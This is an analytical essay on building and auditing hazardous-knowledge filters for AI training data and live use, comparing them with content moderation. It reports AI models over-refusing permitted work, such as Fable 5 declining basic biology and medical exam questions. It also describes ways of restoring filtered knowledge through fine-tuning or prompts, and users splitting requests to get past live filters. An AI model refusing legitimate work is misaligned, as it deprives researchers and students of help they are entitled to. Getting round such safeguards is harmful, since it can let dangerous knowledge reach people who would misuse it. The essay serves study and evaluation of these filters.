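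None of these researchers checked whether identity terms or dialect still raise the chance of a flag. Chakrabarti and colleagues say contradictory training may reduce such biases but haven't run a systematic audit, and Majumdar and colleagues leave the question to later work. A platform could run the old test of swapping "gay" for "straight" in a harmless sentence. It could also edit the policy. If a model flags an insult to Catholics and quotes the rule protecting religious groups, the platform can delete religion from the protected list, along with any other rule that covers the post, and run the model again. If the model still flags the post, its decision didn't depend on the rule it quoted.

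## How filters for hazardous knowledge are built

Having a large language model check every item would take even more computing for a training corpus than for a social platform. O'Brien and colleagues had to filter 410 million web documents before training their models, and a web document is usually much longer than a post. Their filter for dangerous biology instead uses a blocklist and a small classifier, and building and running it took less than 1% as much computing as training the model. They published most of the details, so a reader can follow the filter through the same five steps as a moderation system.

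### A benchmark in place of a policy

O'Brien and colleagues used a benchmark, WMDP-Bio, in place of a policy. It is a public set of 1,273 multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but not dangerous in itself. The questions fall into six categories: dual-use virology, bioweapons and bioterrorism, reverse genetics and easy editing, enhanced potential pandemic pathogens, viral vector research, and expanding access. These categories were in effect the written policy, but they name subjects rather than harms. Some of the subjects have major medical uses, such as viral vectors, which are a standard tool of gene therapy.

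The researchers gave the reviewer guidelines to a language model, Meta's open Llama 3.3 70B, instead of to people. Llama compared web pages with a list of categories, which the researchers blacked out in the published prompt. It had to mark a page as hazardous if the page matched any item on the list or was a borderline case, and to lean toward that label for technical text about Covid. Unlike Facebook's guidelines, which allowed speech by default, these made removal the default.

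Many of the labels came with the benchmark. Its makers had collected 24,453 scientific papers on the target subjects, including those they had used to write the questions, and 66,360 papers on general biology. A paper's label records only which collection it came from, not whether anyone judged it dangerous. Because the web contains more than scientific papers, O'Brien and colleagues had a smaller language model rewrite papers as lectures, articles and exams. They also added about 75,000 web pages that Llama had labeled. Their classifier's training set had 198,184 documents, about a third of them labeled hazardous.

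To build the blocklist, Llama picked out technical terms that seldom occur in ordinary writing from the papers on the target subjects. (The main text says all 24,453 papers were used, but an appendix says 15,231, the share set aside for training.) Llama then checked each term again and kept those it classified as relevant to biological risk. The researchers also required at least 40% of a term's occurrences in the labeled papers to come from the target subjects, so up to 60% could come from ordinary biology. The final list has 6,178 terms. A random sample of 100 includes the ordinary medical terms "microcephaly", "memory B cells" and "immunosuppressive therapies".

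A document goes to the classifier only if it contains two or more listed terms. This excludes pages that mention one term in passing, but a paper on immunology will usually contain several. The classifier is a version of ModernBERT, a small text model. It reads a long document in chunks and flags the whole document if any chunk scores above the threshold, so longer documents are more likely to be flagged, as they were under the C4 word list.

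### How much the filter removed

O'Brien and colleagues preferred to remove too much rather than too little. For their main filtered models, they used only the blocklist to filter the data for pretraining, the long first stage of training. They dropped every document with two listed terms, which removed 8.42% of the documents, or about 34.5 million.

A shorter second stage used 89 million documents, with a larger share of scientific text. In this stage, the researchers compared the blocklist alone with versions that added the classifier.

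| Filter for the second stage | Documents removed |
|---|---|
| Blocklist alone | 9.36% |
| Blocklist, then classifier with a threshold of 0.0105 | 4.96% |
| Blocklist, then classifier with a threshold of 0.5 | 2.02% |

Even with the very low threshold of 0.0105, the classifier cleared nearly half of the documents that the blocklist had flagged. The researchers chose that threshold because of its results on the second-stage data, where it removed about 5% of the documents. They seem to have based the choice more on how much text they were willing to lose than on how sure the classifier should be.

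### Measured errors

O'Brien and colleagues report precision and recall only for the blocklist, on two sets of test documents.

| Test documents | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific papers and rewritten versions of them | 0.58 | 0.98 |
| The same, plus web pages labeled by Llama | 0.44 | 0.98 |

The recall of 0.98 mainly describes scientific papers from the same collection that supplied the listed terms. The web pages in the second row add almost no information about recall, because the researchers picked them from pages the blocklist had already flagged. The blocklist was bound to catch every hazardous page among them, and the published counts match this exactly. The counts don't show how many hazardous web pages contain fewer than two listed terms.

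The same web pages do give a rough idea of the blocklist's precision on the web. Llama labeled only about 8,500 of the 75,000 hazardous, or one in nine, even though it was instructed to lean toward that label. If the sample is typical, about 30 million of the 34.5 million documents removed from the pretraining data were harmless even by the filter's own broad definition. With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier would have removed 0.94% of the pretraining documents, also about a ninth as many as the blocklist flagged. This only weakly confirms the estimate, because the classifier was trained partly on Llama's labels.

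The researchers did not measure either filter's errors on the actual training data, because labeling enough of it would have been too much work. They infer from their models' poor scores on WMDP-Bio that recall was high. This inference is reasonable for the subjects the benchmark covers, but if the filters missed documents on a dangerous subject outside the benchmark, the score would not be affected.

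### What legitimate text it removed

O'Brien and colleagues read a few documents from each source, chosen at random from those that the blocklist and classifier had together removed from the second stage. Most of the removed documents were scientific papers, commonly on biomedicine, public health or virology. The sample included a review of whether infections cause Crohn's disease, a study of patients with hepatitis B and a Wikipedia article on combining antibiotics.

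The filter also removed documents that had little to do with biology, including a news story about Covid and oil prices, the Wikipedia page of a college basketball tournament that the pandemic cut short, and a programmer's question about protecting software from copying. Another was a set of French translation exercises, one of which mentioned drought monitoring. The researchers had trained the classifier only on English, which they suspect is why it misclassified translation exercises.

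The researchers found that nontechnical writing about the pandemic was a common source of false positives. Mentions of Covid had probably become a shortcut for identifying hazardous text, because coronavirus research appears in the target papers and seldom in the general ones. The researchers had tried to prevent this in the blocklist by telling Llama to leave out words that the pandemic had made common. They conclude that their filters probably have high false positive rates and that more precise filters are possible.

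### What the models lost

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on filtered and unfiltered data. They first had to fix the test, WMDP-Bio, because it also has shortcuts that let a model answer correctly without knowing the subject. Always picking the longest answer scores 46%, while random guessing would score 25%. They dropped 405 questions that three other models had all answered correctly from the answer choices alone.

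The "choices shown" column in the table uses the 868 remaining questions. For the "choices hidden" column, the model saw only the question, and the researchers checked which of the four answers it assigned the highest probability. The last column averages MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, with three tests of reading and common sense.

| Pretraining filter / second-stage filter | Biothreat, choices shown | Biothreat, choices hidden | MMLU | General average |
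|---|---|---|---|---|
| None / none | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Blocklist / blocklist | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Blocklist / blocklist and classifier | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |
| Blocklist and classifier / blocklist and classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% | 57.4% |

Filtering removed about half of the model's advantage over guessing when the model could see the answer choices, and nearly all of it when it couldn't. General ability hardly changed. In the second stage, using the blocklist alone removed nearly four million more documents than using it with the classifier, but brought no clear gain in safety, doing better on one biothreat test and worse on the other.

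The unfiltered model was weak in biology. Llama 3.1 8B, a model of similar size, scored 65% on the test with choices shown. The experiment therefore can't show how well the same filter would work for a much more capable model, which might learn more from the documents the filter missed.

To test neighboring knowledge, the researchers used MMLU's questions on high school and college biology. They left out its virology and medical genetics questions because these overlap heavily with WMDP-Bio. That makes sense for a measure of harmless knowledge, but virology and medical genetics are also the legitimate fields that this filter is most likely to damage. O'Brien and colleagues came to think that filters more often remove too little text than too much, since losing a tenth of the data did so little harm. The general scores support this for overall ability, but they are little evidence of what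 a virologist would lose.

### Putting the knowledge back

Anyone with the model's weights can try to teach it the material that was filtered out. O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models further on 305 million tokens of papers from the target subjects, for up to 10,000 steps. The models' biothreat scores rose but stayed noticeably below the unfiltered model's. Training on ordinary Wikipedia text, which had undone the safeguards added to finished models, did not raise the filtered models' scores.

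The researchers concede that 10,000 steps isn't many, because someone able to run 100 can run thousands more at little extra cost. They expect finding good data to be harder, and note that the WMDP papers and questions cost more than $200,000 to produce. They also got around every defense they tried by training the models further and putting a paper's abstract in the prompt, which restored the models' ability to answer questions about that paper.

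*DETER* (2026) found less encouraging results. It used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a hazardous subject and tested whether models could be trained against filtered text as well as denied it. Its largest filtered model, with about a billion parameters, matched an unfiltered one at predicting medical articles after further training on only 100,000 tokens, about as much text as a novel. The two experiments measured different things, and a model can probably get better at predicting medical prose by picking up its vocabulary and style, without learning enough facts to pass an exam. But the gap between 100,000 tokens and 305 million is so wide that a claim that filtering leaves a model without a dangerous ability needs a test close to the actual harm.

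### Filters that developers describe

Anthropic's experiment had a written policy. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) describe a "constitution" defining the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear content that the company wanted to remove. They compared several kinds of filter, including a list of hazardous names, a simple classifier based on pairs of words, and a small language model trained on labeled examples. They also prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model, with the constitution. Another method flagged any document that a "canary" model specialized in harmful text predicted much better than an ordinary model did.

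Chen and colleagues found that a prompted model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored highest on the test documents, with an F1 of 0.96, while a small trained model scored 0.94. Claude was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so they scanned everything with the small model and tried adding Claude as a second check. Models trained on the doubly checked data did slightly better on hazardous questions than models trained on unfiltered data, although the filtering was meant to make them do worse.

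The researchers suggest that the test documents were too unlike real web pages. Claude wrote them by answering hazardous questions from WMDP and harmless chemistry and biology questions from MMLU. The researchers also suspect that labeled examples convey the definition of harm better than a simple prompt, which fits OpenAI's experience with its own classifiers. Some of the increase may be noise. A lead of 0.02 in F1 on artificial documents did not predict which filter would work.

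Chen and colleagues at Anthropic chose the small model alone with a threshold of 0.939. Filtering this way cut the trained model's accuracy on the hazardous questions from 33.7% to 30.8%, which removed a third of its advantage over guessing. They picked this threshold because it caused no significant drop on any harmless test, including chemistry and biology, where an aggressive filter did the most damage. They thus put less weight on misses than O'Brien and colleagues did. The two results can't be compared fairly because the models and tests differed. Chen and colleagues also read samples of the flagged text and found that it matched what they wanted to remove, which is evidence of good precision but not of good recall.

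Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested filtering individual tokens, so that one passage doesn't cause a whole document to be lost. Their classifier marks the tokens, and the model then either reads them without learning to predict them or sees a placeholder instead. They lacked the resources to train models large enough to show dangerous abilities, so they used medicine as a stand-in for the hazard and biology as the neighboring field to protect.

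Filtering tokens harmed biology ability less than filtering documents did, for the same loss of medical ability, and this advantage grew with model size. At the largest size, 1.8 billion parameters, the token-filtered model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one 7,000th of the computing, compared with about one 30th for document filtering. The token-filtered models scored around chance on two medical exams, with no noticeable loss on biology questions. Rathi and Radford also found that a poor classifier can still work if the developer lowers its threshold, which removes more harmless text, and has enough computing for pretraining.

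Medicine is a much larger and more distinct subject than the part of virology that matters for weapons, so these results may overstate how well filtering would work on real hazards. The test may also miss some of the filter's mistakes, because in *DETER* the same classifier chose which web text to remove and sorted the web text used for testing. A medical subject that the classifier overlooked could therefore be missing from the test too. *DETER* added outside medical texts and exams partly to make up for this.

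Most other developers have published far less about their filters, and O'Brien and colleagues name OpenAI's gpt-oss as an example. Some filters don't yet cover hazardous knowledge as a separate subject. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing duplicates, sexual content and personal data from the model's training text, and leaves detection tailored to individual harms to future work.

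### A blocklist for writing about AI

A similar filter with a different target shows how much harmless text a blocklist can catch when it is designed to miss nothing. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether models behave worse because their training data contains so much text about AI systems behaving badly. They needed a filter that would remove this text, along with most other discussion of AI, from the same kind of training data that O'Brien and colleagues had used.

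Tice and colleagues wrote their list by hand and checked it against 529 documents they had labeled, 230 of which described AI systems or other intelligent nonhuman beings in conflict with people. They required the list to catch all 230 and to remove less than 10% of the training data. The final list flagged 9.30% of the pretraining documents and 7.88% of the second-stage documents.

The filter removes any document that contains certain terms, including the names of AI companies and of fictional machines such as HAL 9000, as well as general vocabulary such as "LLM" and "transformer". It also removes documents that contain both a word for an intelligent machine, such as "robot", and a negative word, such as "dangerous" or "kills". The two words can be far apart because the filter searches the whole document, so it could easily remove an article about safety equipment for factory robots.

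The list caught many technical documents, articles and essays on science, software, biology and ecology, and military and government affairs. "Machine learning" and "transformers" were among the terms that triggered it most often. One removed document was a news report on a public meeting about the ethics of military AI, which mentioned a robot that searches for land mines. The report discusses the dangers of AI, so removing it fits the filter's purpose, but a developer who wanted a model to know about AI policy would want to keep it.

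Perfect recall on the 230 documents would be weak evidence of perfect recall on the web, because Tice and colleagues built the list to catch those particular documents. They say a filter this crude is probably unsuitable for models meant for real use. Over-removal mattered less for their experiment, and all their models performed about equally well on general tests. The filtered model chose the misaligned action (one that served the AI against its developers' wishes) in 31% of test scenarios, compared with 45% for the unfiltered model. Adding about 1% invented documents about well-behaved AI systems, without any filtering, was much more effective against this kind of tendency, cutting the rate to 9%.

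### Wrong flags in live use

When a filter runs on live conversations, its false positives affect people who are waiting for an answer. Anthropic describes such errors in a classifier that looks for dangerous conversations about nuclear weapons. It flagged some harmless discussions of current events, which were cleared in a further step that reviewed several flagged conversations together for context. Anthropic concluded that real conversations often fall into gray areas that are hard to reproduce in synthetic data. The classifier also caught alarming prompts from the company's own testers, who didn't know it was running. The account doesn't establish how often false positives occur, and it covers only nuclear questions. They may well be more common in biology and chemistry, where students and researchers routinely ask about pathogens and toxic substances for their work.

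## Do the moderation cases predict how hazard filters will fail?

Hazardous-knowledge filters are too new to have much of a public record, so predictions of how they will fail have to rely on other evidence. Moderation cases are the obvious candidate, but they are a good guide only where the two kinds of filter fail for the same reasons. Perspective learned to treat "gay" as a warning sign because its training comments contained few harmless uses of the word. A hazard filter could make the same kind of mistake if its training data contained few harmless uses of a term.

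The argument has four premises:

1. A hazard filter goes through the same five steps as a moderation filter, from written policy to threshold.
2. In the moderation cases, filters relied on shortcuts wherever violating and permitted text shared vocabulary.
3. Hazardous and legitimate technical writing share vocabulary.
4. Nobody in a position to notice a hazard filter's errors hears about them.

If all four hold, over-removal will concentrate in legitimate fields close to the hazard, such as virology and immunology, and misses will concentrate in hazardous text that lacks the usual words. Both kinds of error can go unnoticed. These predictions cover where errors will occur, not how many there will be or whether a developer is wrong to accept them.

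### Do experts agree about hazard?

The published hazard filters go through the five steps, although some begin with a substitute for a written policy. O'Brien and colleagues used a benchmark as their policy, while Anthropic's researchers wrote a definition, and both teams ended up with labels, a classifier and a threshold. A skeptic could still doubt that the steps distort the policy as much as they did in moderation. Whether a remark is an insult is partly a matter of opinion and whether a laboratory protocol works is not, so experts judging hazard might agree much better than crowd workers judging insults.

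*CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) contains 430 cybersecurity tasks built around software with known flaws. One part of each task asks a model for a proof of concept, a minimal demonstration that the flaw is real. Defenders need such demonstrations to test their systems, but attackers can build on them. Three security experts, with more than five years' experience on average, rated each request from 1 to 4, with higher ratings meaning that less work would remain to turn a correct answer into a usable attack.

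The experts agreed with each other more than the crowd workers who judged personal attacks on Wikipedia did, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.615 compared with 0.45. Pairs of experts gave the same rating 52.5% of the time. They agreed 82.4% of the time on whether a request was safe (1 or 2) or risky (3 or 4), so they still disagreed more than one time in six on the decision a filter would have to make. If half the requests were risky, chance alone would produce 50% agreement, and 82.4% would correspond to a kappa of about 0.65.

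The comparison is rough because the two studies used different scales and the cybersecurity requests fall on the boundary between defense and attack. Preparation may also affect agreement between labelers as much as the subject does. The two researchers who labeled Bluesky posts first wrote a shared codebook, and they agreed more closely than these experts did.

Hazard labels have an advantage over toxicity labels because they can be tested by experiment. Saebo and colleagues asked two AI models to build full attacks, with and without a working proof of concept to start from. When experts had rated the proof of concept 4, having it raised one model's successes from 15 to 26 out of 27 tasks and the other's from 21 to 26. For those rated 3, successes rose from 14 to 17 out of 24 and from 11 to 18. The numbers are small, but they show that the ratings measured something besides the experts'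 opinions. In biology, though, building a weapon to test its label would be unacceptable, so this check is missing where a mistake could do the most harm.

Even perfect agreement wouldn't prevent shortcuts. Perspective's shortcut for "gay" came from the choice of comments, not from wrong labels.

### The harmless examples that were left out

The evidence supports the claim that filters learn shortcuts when a word found in both forbidden and harmless text is much more common in the forbidden examples and the sample has too few harmless uses of it. Adding the missing harmless text repaired much of the damage. The evidence doesn't show that filters relied on shortcuts wherever vocabulary overlapped. Researchers wrote up the famous cases because something had gone wrong, so the record contains few filters that handled shared words well. Even in Perspective's training comments, "feminist" was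 no more common in toxic comments than in comments generally.

In the best-documented case, part of a hazard filter's training data has the same skew, by design. The classifier that O'Brien and colleagues trained learned what harmless biology looks like partly from general biology papers supplied with the benchmark. That collection excludes papers on the target subjects, along with other papers whose keywords matched the topics of the benchmark's biosecurity questions. The exclusions separate the two collections cleanly, but they also remove harmless virology papers that use the same terms as hazardous ones, which are the examples a classifier needs. Jigsaw would have produced a similar problem by deleting every harmless comment containing "gay" before training.

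O'Brien and colleagues partly made up for this. Of the 130,667 documents their classifier learned to treat as harmless, 53,051 were web pages that contained at least two blocklist terms but that Llama had judged harmless. They added these pages to make the training set more like the web, but the pages also help balance it, as Wikipedia passages did for Jigsaw's researchers. Web pages probably include more pandemic news than harmless academic virology, however, so the gap in the scientific papers probably remained. The filter also still removed some stories about Covid.

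The easiest of the four premises to defend is that hazardous and legitimate technical writing share vocabulary. The removed documents that O'Brien and colleagues published include an article on why the body rejects transplanted lungs, a question about single-cell RNA sequencing, and an explanation of how to study protein levels in prostate cancer. None is about weapons, but all use the language of molecular biology. The best objection is that some subjects are easier to separate, as Rathi and Radford found with medicine, but the virology that matters for weapons is much less distinct from related subjects.

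Filters on live use offer more direct evidence. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 61 routine tasks adapted from published research and 46 tasks that conceal a hazard. One routine task asks for peptides that bind to a cobra toxin, which an antivenom developer might want. One hidden-hazard task asks for help producing an unnamed protein, and only the attached sequence file reveals that it is a toxin. Across 16 combinations of a model and the software that runs it, refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the hidden-hazard tasks. Nearly every combination refused the routine tasks more often than the hidden-hazard tasks.

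The argument predicts this pattern, but the benchmark uses tasks chosen to bring it out. Many of the routine tasks contain words such as "pathogen", and the hidden-hazard tasks avoid them. The results are therefore weak evidence of how often real requests take either form. Wintermute and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.91 between the two refusal rates, which they take as a sign that both depend on surface text. A simpler explanation is that some providers set stricter filters than others, and stricter filters refuse more requests of every kind.

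### Could a model read the definition instead?

Newer models can apply a written rule, and the rule can specify how to treat vocabulary that harmful and harmless texts share. For example, a definition of hazardous biology could allow studies of the immune response to a virus. When Majumdar and colleagues gave models Bluesky's detailed rules, the models flagged about half as many random posts as they did with bare definitions. If hazard filters worked the same way, the moderation failures of 2017 would be a poor guide to them.

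The biosecurity benchmark partly supports this. Most refusals came from the providers' screening software, which blocked requests before the model began to reason about them. For GPT-5.5, the screening blocked 40% of the routine tasks, and the model itself refused 4%.

But those models were asked to do the tasks. Wintermute and colleagues also asked models to judge whether each task should go ahead on biosecurity grounds, which is closer to what a filter does. The screening again blocked 40% of the routine tasks for GPT-5.5, and the model then refused another 20%, or a third of those that reached it. GPT-5.5 and xAI's Grok correctly refused slightly more of the hidden hazards, between 14.5% and 19.6%, compared with 13% when asked to do the work. Wintermute and colleagues call these estimates preliminary because the screening let so few runs through.

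A large model that reasons about what it reads may avoid some of the shortcuts that small classifiers can learn, but it can also treat ordinary research as suspect when told to look for danger. Running it on all the training data is also too expensive, so a small classifier, with any shortcuts it has learned, still has to choose which documents the large model reviews.

### Old text does not adapt

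Much of the decay in platforms' filters comes from users who adapt. Spammers change their wording when a filter starts to catch them, and people who want to insult each other find new spellings. A hazard filter on an old corpus doesn't face this problem, because a web page written in 2015 won't change to get past a filter built in 2025.

Hazardous text can still lack the usual words when no one is trying to hide it. O'Brien and colleagues used a blocklist drawn from scientific papers in a benchmark, so it reflects how those papers describe their subject. A document that is in another language or is mostly data may contain few of its terms. The hidden-hazard tasks show the same weakness in live filters, because the danger was in an attached file rather than in the request.

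Live filters also face people who do adapt. Some users concealed both their location and the purpose of their work, according to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*, which summarizes New York Times reporting. The prediction about misses should therefore be weaker for training-data filters than for live filters, and weaker for both than if every author of hazardous text were trying to evade detection.

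There is little evidence so far on how much a filter's misses affect the finished model. *DETER* removed the fifth of its web text that scored highest for medicine but didn't vary the quality of the classifier. It lists missed parts of the subject among its unresolved problems.

### Hazards larger and smaller than a document

Moderators usually judge one post at a time, and most of their rules assume that a violation is contained in a single post. Bullying was a partial exception because it can depend on a history between two people. Hazardous knowledge may be a much more serious exception, since a set of individually harmless documents could together teach something dangerous.

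Tom's Guide describes this problem for live requests, where someone can divide a large project into dozens of innocent-looking tasks, each of which may be what a legitimate scientist would ask. It is harder to say whether the same is true of documents in a training corpus. A model learns from all of them and may be able to connect a method in one paper with a finding in another. If it can, a filter that correctly classified every document would still leave the hazard in place. The moderation cases don't predict this failure, because platforms seldom had to look for it.

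Hazardous text can also make up only a small part of a document. Rathi and Radford found that models can learn a subject from short passages inside longer documents, so a filter that deletes whole documents must discard a lot of harmless text to catch them.

Both problems are reasons to test the finished model as well as the filter. Testers can check whether the model can do something dangerous without knowing which documents taught it. But their tests may also miss a dangerous combination that nobody thought of when choosing the documents.

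### Why nobody appeals

The Brazilian user whose breast cancer post Instagram removed knew about the removal and had a reason to object. When a developer drops a web page from its training data, the page's author usually neither knows nor has a reason to object.

The developer doesn't notify the author when a filter removes her page from the training data. The page stays online, so she has lost no readers and has little reason to object if she finds out. This is a moral difference from moderation, since the filter silences nobody. But the filter reduces the model's knowledge, and the users who bear that loss can't identify it. A virologist who gets a poor answer can't tell whether the filter removed the relevant papers or the model didn't learn them. The developer can't tell either without a twin model trained on unfiltered text, and would have to train the model further or start again to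 fix a mistake.

C4 is the closest precedent because its word list also filtered training data. No author of a deleted page had complained before outside researchers rebuilt the corpus with and without the list and showed that it removed too much.

By contrast, people often do hear about the errors of filters on live use. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, screens requests about biology and some other subjects. NDTV Profit's *Claude Fable 5 AI Model Refuses To Explain Caterpillar Metamorphosis Into Butterfly* (2026) reports that users posted screenshots of the model declining basic biology questions. A message to users described the safeguards as "intentionally broad right now". Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* later explained that starting with a very broad classifier let the company give people access to the model while it worked on the filter.

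Some errors stay hidden even in live use. When the filter flagged a request to Fable 5 in Anthropic's own apps, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log and not in the answer, so people testing Fable 5 had to search the logs to find out which model they had tested. Users also rarely complain when a filter misses a dangerous request, because the person who gets the answer usually wanted it.

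Several checks could substitute for appeals against a training-data filter. The developer could have specialists read a random sample of what the filter removed, as the Oversight Board advised Facebook to do with its automated removals. It could also train two small models, one on filtered and one on unfiltered text, and compare their scores on exams in neighboring fields. The exams should cover virology and medical genetics, which O'Brien and colleagues left out of their test of harmless biology. Finally, the developer could invite specialists who use the finished model to report weak answers, then check whether the filter removed an unusual amount of text on those subjects.

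O'Brien and colleagues suggest a remedy that avoids retraining. Because a filtered model can still use information in its prompt, a company that runs the model on its own servers could give it access to a database of dual-use papers when it is serving trusted users. This wouldn't work for a model with public weights, since the developer no longer controls who uses it or what information they give it.

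O'Brien and colleagues withheld the documents they had removed, so outsiders cannot count the filter's mistakes, an obstacle C4's auditors did not face. The precaution is reasonable, because a collection of everything a hazard filter caught would be useful to people who want to cause harm. Vetted reviewers could read the documents under controlled access. Wintermute and colleagues already restrict access to most of their benchmark for similar reasons.

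### Is over-removal a price worth paying?

A developer can accept every prediction about over-removal and still argue that it is worthwhile, because deleting some harmless immunology papers does little harm compared with helping someone start an epidemic. When it launched Fable 5, Anthropic said that it had tuned the safeguards conservatively and that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. O'Brien and colleagues removed more than 8% of their training documents, and their model's scores on general tests barely fell.

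The benefit of filtering may also be larger for hazardous knowledge than it was in moderation. O'Brien and colleagues cite other researchers' experiments in which models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to push into harmful behavior than models trained on everything. Their own filtered models resisted attempts to restore the missing biology much better than earlier methods had. They suggest that producing toxic text requires no precise knowledge, so removing examples doesn't remove the ability, whereas scientific facts come from a small number of documents. This is speculation, but if it is right, the record of toxicity filters is a poor guide to how well a hazard filter keeps dangerous knowledge out of a model, even if it is a good guide to the side effects.

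The weakness in the reply is that a small average loss can hide a large loss in one subject. Suppose harmless virology makes up 5,000 documents in a corpus of a million, and a filter deletes 4,500 of them. The corpus loses less than half a percent of its documents, but virology loses 90%. Whether the filter is worth using depends on the loss in virology, which general tests don't measure.

Fable 5 shows how concentrated such losses can be. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026) tested the model on eight sets of medical and biological questions. Fable 5 refused 17.4% of the questions in MedQA, which come from American medical licensing exams, while three other models refused at most 0.4%. Of the questions it refused, 92.3% came from the exam's first step, which covers basic science, compared with 45.1% of those it answered.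 These figures imply that Fable 5 refused about 30% of the basic-science questions and 3% of the later, more clinical ones.

The refusals didn't follow the distance from weapons very closely. Some of the refused questions on another exam were about receptor pharmacology or the electrical activity of the heart. On RareBench, where the model had to suggest diagnoses from lists of symptoms, it refused 99.4% of cases. Okonkwo and colleagues tested five explanations and found that the type of disease predicted refusals best. The model refused nearly all the cases of inherited metabolic disease but answered many involving autoimmune disease in adults. (They attribute these differences to the original prompt, but their figures add up to the 1,011 refusals from a second run, in which they gave the 1,115 refused cases again in neutral wording.)

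These results support the prediction that over-removal clusters by subject, but they are weak evidence that it clusters next to the hazard. They also can't show that a shortcut was the cause, because Anthropic deliberately chose a broad classifier. Either a very broad definition or a narrow one with a bad shortcut could block a question about receptors.

Users blocked by a live filter can ask another model, and in Anthropic's own apps they automatically got an answer from Opus 4.8. A gap that a filter leaves in training data has no such fallback unless the developer adds one, and the developer can't judge how much a gap matters without measuring it.

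### Tests that could prove the argument wrong

The predictions are specific enough to test. The cutoffs in this table are proposals, and a developer should set its own before seeing any results.

| Test | Result that would count against the argument | Run so far |
|---|---|---|
| Swap terms in otherwise identical text | The verdict changes in fewer than 1% of pairs | Only approximated, in live filters |
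| Sample removed documents by field | The filter removes harmless documents no more often in fields next to the hazard than in distant ones | A few documents read, no rates by field |
| Have two teams label independently from one definition | Their F1 is at least 0.9, and disagreements don't cluster in neighboring fields | One team of experts with shared guidelines, in cybersecurity |
| Rerun the filter after each change | Verdicts on a fixed set of documents change only where the definition changed | Anecdotes from live use |

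Swapping terms, the method that exposed bias in Perspective's scores, needs care with hazard filters because replacing a common cold virus with a deadly one in a laboratory protocol can change the hazard. The tester should therefore use passages where experts confirm that the name doesn't affect the hazard, such as an article on how an outbreak affected oil prices. If 300 such pairs produced no changed verdict, the true rate of changed verdicts would probably be below 1%. To find misses, the tester would take text that experts consider hazardous, replace the telltale terms with plain descriptions and check whether the filter still catches it.

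The biosecurity benchmark comes close to this test, but its routine and hidden-hazard tasks differ by much more than a few words. When Okonkwo and colleagues changed the wording around the symptoms but kept the symptoms the same, 90.7% of the refused cases were still refused. The filter was evidently reacting to the medical content rather than the instructions, but the experiment doesn't identify which words triggered the refusals.

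The useful figure for each field is the share of its harmless documents that the filter removes. Reading only the removed documents can't provide it, since many of them may be virology papers simply because the corpus contains a lot of virology. A developer can estimate the share by drawing, say, 400 documents at random from each field, having specialists mark the harmless ones and running the filter on them. The estimates would be accurate to about five percentage points.

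O'Brien and colleagues published two removed documents from each of six sources. These twelve examples were enough to reveal the problem with Covid stories, but they are grouped by collection, such as Wikipedia or StackExchange, rather than by field. The researchers judged that most of the documents removed from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, were probably harmless.

A similar sample can look for misses, as the Bluesky researchers did with unlabeled posts that resembled moderated ones. A developer could have experts review the 1,000 documents that passed the filter and were closest in meaning to known hazardous ones. If the first stage is a blocklist, any document it misses has too few listed terms by definition, so the question is whether there are more than a few such documents. If the experts found none, the prediction about misses would be in doubt.

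Two teams would receive the same written definition, and each would write its own guidelines and label the same documents without conferring. The experts in the cybersecurity study all worked from one set of detailed instructions, so their results show how well people agree after someone has already turned the definition into guidelines. Two teams that each wrote their own guidelines would probably agree less, and the difference would measure drift that no later test of the classifier can detect. Chakrabarti and colleagues required the same 0.9 cutoff for their moderation policies.

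The teams should also name the clause behind each verdict. Majumdar and colleagues found that two models cited similar parts of the policy when they agreed on a Bluesky post (a rank correlation of 0.82 between how often each model cited each rule) and less similar parts when they disagreed (0.58). Cited clauses can't prove what a person or a model was thinking, but they help the policy's writers find the parts to check.

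A developer runs a training-data filter once for each corpus, so drift over time would appear between one generation of a model and the next. With live filters, it can appear within days. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), a bede.im post by a researcher who uses these models, describes Claude Opus refusing to explain DNA structure in the same week that it freely discussed the genomics of dangerous viruses. The post also reports that Claude Opus 5 answered a question about removing human cells from patient samples before sequencing, while Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. This is one person's experience, but Wintermute and colleagues, who ran every task three times, also found that refusals varied between runs. A developer should therefore run the unchanged filter twice before comparing it with a new version, to find out how much of the difference is noise.

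None of these tests checks whether errors can go unnoticed. To test that, a developer could deliberately remove all the harmless text on one narrow subject, such as a single family of plant viruses, from a small model's training data, then have its usual evaluators test the model without telling them about the removal. If their usual tests reveal the gap, the worry about hidden losses is exaggerated. If the scores look normal, the same tests would probably miss an accidental gap of that size.

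### Practices worth borrowing

Trust-and-safety teams, which run moderation on platforms, have routines that would make these tests easier to repeat. One is to check every new version of a filter against a reference set, a fixed collection of items that experts have labeled.

Reference sets for biology have begun to appear. *BioTIER* (2026) has 542 prompts, written by 15 specialists with doctorates and approved by consensus in three rounds of review. Models should refuse 398 of them and answer the other 144, so the set can measure over-removal as well as misses. But requiring consensus excludes the prompts that divide specialists, which are the ones most likely to expose a gap in a definition. Publishing the reviewers' first votes would preserve a record of those disagreements.

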